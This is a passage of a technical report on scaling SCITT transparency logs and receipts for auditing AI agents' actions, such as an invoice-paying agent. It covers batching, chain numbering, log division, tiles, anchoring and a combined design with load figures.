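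A stricter rule would leave the company less discretion. In Emirdag's format, each tool call has a field that shows whether the call can write to another system. The company could register a list of its tools that can do this in advance and promise a separate entry for every call to the bank interface. An auditor's software could then search the batches for bank calls without a separate entry, with no need to argue about which calls are material.

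### Numbering records without waiting

Software has to build each of Emirdag's chains one record at a time, and the speed depends on who assigns the sequence numbers. If the service does, every record needs a round trip over the network. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the limit is

1 second ÷ 0.05 seconds = 20 records a second

This assumes that the service assigns the number before it adds the record to its tree. The limit would not affect a single invoice agent. But a thousand copies that share an identifier and work the same eight hours produce about 17 records a second on average, so any burst would create a queue.

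If the company numbers the records itself, signing speed limits how fast one chain can grow. At 0.45 milliseconds per signature, the time Figuera measured on a laptop, the limit is about 2,200 records a second. The company then has to store the latest number and hash safely. If staff restore a failed server from an old backup, it may issue the same number twice, and an auditor could not easily distinguish this accident from fraud. The company can also renumber its records until it registers them.

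Parallel chains are another way around the limit. Emirdag's chains for different agents don't wait for each other, and the format has an optional field that identifies each running copy of an agent. If every copy had its own chain, a thousand copies could produce 20,000 records a second even with numbers from the service. But the chains wouldn't show whether one copy acted before another, and the company could hide a whole chain. To let an auditor know how many chains to expect, it would have to register the opening and closing of each one.

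An agent that starts sub-agents needs something between one chain and many unrelated ones. Suppose the invoice agent starts three helpers, which check the invoice, the order and the supplier's bank account at the same time:

```
main agent   M1 -- M2 ------------------ M3 -- M4
                   |                     |
invoice            +-- A1 -- A2 ---------+
order              +-- B1 ---------------+
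account            +-- C1 -- C2 -- C3 ---+
```

Record M2 lists the three helpers, and each helper's first record contains the hash of M2. Record M3 contains the last hash of each helper's chain. Anyone with the records can see that A2 came after M2 and before M3, but not whether A2 came before C1. This partial order loses little information, because a single chain would only show the order in which the records reached the logging software. If B1 is missing, M3 contains only two hashes, although M2 lists three helpers.

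Existing formats support only parts of this. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format lets a record cite the hash of an event in another agent's log and marks events that happened at the same time, but their recorder writes each agent's events in a single sequence. Emirdag's records can name a parent record by its identifier, but this doesn't commit the company to the parent's content. The first record of every chain must also start from 32 zero bytes, so A1 can't start from the hash of M2. The company could put that hash among the external references, but no standard check would cover it there.

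| Method | Highest rate | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, numbered by the service | 20 records a second | Speed |
| One chain, numbered by the company | About 2,200 a second | Early protection against renumbering |
| A chain for each copy, numbered by the service | 20 a second for each copy | Order between copies |
| Chains that split and rejoin, numbered by the company | About 2,200 a second for each helper | Order between helpers that work at the same time |

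For most agents, local numbering with frequent registration seems the best choice.

### Dividing a log by operator or by month

A service can divide its records by operator, so that auditing one company takes less work. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this by letting a service use a separate issuer name for each customer, such as tenant1.ts.example.

A transparency service can also start a new log every month. Certificate logs are already divided by time period. Cloudflare's Nimbus2026, for example, takes certificates that expire in 2026. In the base case without batching, one month's logs would hold about 150 terabytes across all operators. After the month ends, the service can move its log to cheaper storage, and an auditor who has checked it doesn't have to check it again.

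Under RFC 9943, an append-only log contains a service's entire registration history. Each monthly log would therefore count as a separate service, with its own name and the registration policy as one of its entries. The April log should also begin with the final root of the March log. Otherwise, the company and the service could add a record to the March log in April and claim it had always been there.

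Dividing logs makes records harder to find. If logs are divided by month, and the agent pays invoice 2207 in late March and the supplier refunds 80 euros in April, the two records are in different logs. Searching seven years of records means searching 84 logs. If logs are divided by operator, the company's payment order and the bank's confirmation may also be in different logs. A search service could cover many logs, but it might leave out some statements.

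Batching makes this harder because the invoice number is inside the batch, so a search of the log for invoice 2207 finds nothing. If each agent has its own batches, a search for agent ap-7 finds two or three roots a day, and the searcher must then ask the company for the records. If the company puts several agents' records in the same batch, the search for ap-7 fails too.

If the company sorted each batch by subject, it could show the records for invoices 2206, 2207 and 2208 and prove that they are adjacent in the tree. This would show that the batch contains only one record about invoice 2207. Birkholz and colleagues mention such proofs of non-inclusion as an option but don't define them. An auditor would also have to check that the company had sorted the whole batch correctly.

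### Static tiles

If a service stores the tree as tiles, more auditors can download the log with little extra load on the service. In the format that Tessera and Sunlight use, a full tile holds 256 neighbouring hashes, or 8 kilobytes, and never changes, so ordinary web caches can deliver copies without contacting the service.

Readers build their own proofs from tiles, which are blocks of the log's hashes, instead of having the service build them. In a log of 9 billion batch statements, a reader's software downloads up to five tiles, or about 40 kilobytes, to extract the 34 hashes for a proof. A supplier who already has a receipt doesn't need any tiles.

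Public caches are unsuitable for confidential entries. But a batch statement reveals little beyond the company's name, a root, a time and the number of records, so a service that receives only batches could perhaps make its log public. Outsiders could then more easily notice a second version of the log, though the record counts would still reveal how busy each company's agents are.

SCRAPI has no request for tiles. Services can add one, but auditors would need a common format to use the same software with every service.

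### Merkle Mountain Ranges and old data

The Merkle Mountain Range has made progress since the July meeting. The IETF mailing list shows a 25 September call to adopt it, and the IETF lists it as a working group document from 21 November 2026.

Bryce's storage layout suits large logs. It keeps the tree as one list, and the service only adds to the end. The hashes for any complete tree are next to each other in the list. For example, a tree over 1,048,576 entries takes up 2,097,151 positions, or 67 megabytes, and its peak is in the last position. The service could delete everything in that range except the 32-byte peak and still add new entries and prove that the log has only grown since then.

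A supplier who kept a record and its receipt could still verify them after the deletion, because the service signed a peak above the record. But a receipt issued right after registration may lead to a very low peak, and the deletion might remove the hashes that connect that peak to the current log. Holders should therefore collect a fresh receipt before the deletion. A supplier who lost the receipt could not get a new one afterward.

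Much of this also works with the Certificate Transparency tree, because complete branches of that tree don't change either. The main advantage of Bryce's design is that old data is easy to find and remove. According to slides from the IETF meeting, several machines can also write to such a log without coordinating. Bryce's draft doesn't explain how, and its procedure for adding an entry uses the entry's position in the list, which depends on all earlier entries. The draft also has no rules for deleting old data.

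RFC 9943 is a larger obstacle to deletion. It requires a data structure from which nobody can delete statements. The log may retain only hashes, but auditors need the signed statements to repeat the registration checks. The most consistent reading seems to be that a service may move old statements to another store but not destroy them. Read strictly, the RFC would rule out even deletions that data protection law requires.

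Closing a whole monthly log after seven years might avoid the conflict, since that log would be a separate service. The architecture gives no procedure for this. SCRAPI advises services to keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to check a receipt, so some duties would continue after the log closed.

### Receipts that arrive later

SCRAPI's 202 response already lets an agent continue without waiting for the receipt, which the company's software collects later. This saves about 26 minutes a day for an agent that takes 500 actions daily.

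Deferral adds requests without reducing the number of records. If the software in the base case submits each record and then requests its receipt three times, the services have to handle 232,000 requests a second. If the service sets the waiting time well, the software requests each receipt only once, which halves the load to 116,000. Also using batches of 200 reduces the load to 580 requests a second.

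In the meantime, the company has nothing to show the bank, because the 202 response carries no signature from the service. Certificate Transparency logs can issue a signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed time. SCITT has no equivalent, and Birkholz and colleagues forbid a service from releasing a receipt before registration. A new profile could define a signed acknowledgement that the service returns within milliseconds, promising to register the record within a minute. If the service missed that deadline, the company could use the acknowledgement to prove it. A bank that accepted acknowledgements could pay sooner, but it would be relying on the service to register the record as promised.

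### Anchoring

An operator can also keep a log of its own and regularly publish its latest root somewhere that it doesn't control. This is called anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain. They link the roots of successive batches by

R(t) = H( M(t) ‖ R(t−1) )

where M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t and R(t) is the value that goes on the blockchain. If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches.

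Larger batches are cheaper but leave events unprotected for longer. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these figures for 100,000 events at one event a second:

| Events per root | Time to fill a batch | Fees on a low-cost network | Fees on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

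They also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten, but missed them at the last event because no later event could reveal a change. With Merkle batches added, the program detected tampering at all ten. But at all ten positions, a second version of the log passed every check except comparison with the anchored roots. These results follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended.

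Anchoring would be much cheaper if the SCITT transparency service anchored its own root. One root every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. At the projected fee of about $0.0023 each on the low-cost network, this would cost about $20 a day, however many records the log contains. If operators instead anchored once every hundred events themselves, the base-case cost would be about $115,000 a day.

Witnesses provide similar protection without the fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain has the advantage that two companies in a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Each company still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the other, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave each operator to publish separately.

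An operator can also delay publishing a root when that suits it. If the operator normally publishes one every five minutes, a two-hour gap on the day of a disputed payment would look suspicious, but an ordinary network failure could also cause it. Someone also has to be watching to notice the gap.

### A combined design for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has 1,000 agents like ap-7. It could combine these remedies as follows:

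1. The agent reads invoice 2207 and compares it with the order. The company's software numbers these actions itself and adds them to an open batch. If the agent starts helpers, their chains split from the main chain and rejoin it.
2. Before it pays, the software signs an order for 480 euros with the invoice as its subject. It registers this order individually and waits about three seconds for the receipt.
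3. The bank checks the order and the receipt, then pays. It puts its own signed record of the payment in one of its batches and sends the supplier a copy with the proof.
4. The company's software adds the result to the open batch, along with any refusals. It closes the batch after 200 actions or five minutes, whichever comes first, and registers the root without making the agent wait.
5. The service starts a new log each month, publishes it as tiles and has witnesses countersign its roots.
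6. An auditor compares the registered orders with the bank's list of payments and examines a random sample of the other actions.

If one action in 20 is a payment order, agents in the base case would produce about 2,900 individual registrations a second. The companies' batches would add 275 and the banks' batches about 15, for a total of roughly 3,200. This is one eighteenth of the original load and well below the 8,000 a second that IPng Networks judged safe for one server. If all the agents worked during the same eight hours, the rate would triple to about 9,600, which two such servers could handle.

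Payment orders make up nine tenths of the remaining load. If one action in five needed its own entry, the rate would rise to about 11,800 a second. The choice of which actions need a receipt beforehand therefore affects the load far more than batch size does. An agent making 25 payments a day would spend a little over a minute a day waiting for receipts.

The company can still rewrite or omit minor actions while a batch is open, which is about 36 seconds on average. It can't do this with a payment order, because the bank won't pay without the receipt.

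RFC 9943 already permits most of this design, but several parts need a common format before different companies' software can work together:

| Part of the design | Position under RFC 9943 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual payment orders | Permitted | A rule that banks agree to enforce |
| Batch roots | Permitted, because the service treats content as opaque | A profile for the tree, the batch statement and the two-part proof |
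| Leaving out minor actions | Permitted, because issuers choose what to register | A published rule that auditors can test |
| Chains that split and rejoin | Permitted as content | A new agent profile, because Emirdag's chains can't start from another chain's hash |
| Monthly logs | Permitted as separate services | A standard link between logs, and a search across them |
| Tiles | Permitted as an addition | A common web interface |
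| Merkle Mountain Range | Permitted with a receipt profile | A finished standard |
| Deferred receipts | Permitted, and defined in SCRAPI | Nothing, unless users want a signed promise |
| Witnesses or anchoring | Not defined | A profile with a field for countersignatures or anchors |
| Deleting old statements | Apparently forbidden | A change to the architecture, or a procedure for closing a log |

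The profile for batches seems the most useful one to write first. It would give the largest saving, and a company could use it with existing services, since they would receive an ordinary signed statement. The profile would have to specify exactly which bytes of a record the company hashes into the tree. Mih has proposed a standard for canonical payload binding to address this step, but in July the proposal had no draft of its own. The batch profile could refer to that standard if the SCITT group adopts and finishes it, but would otherwise need its own rule.
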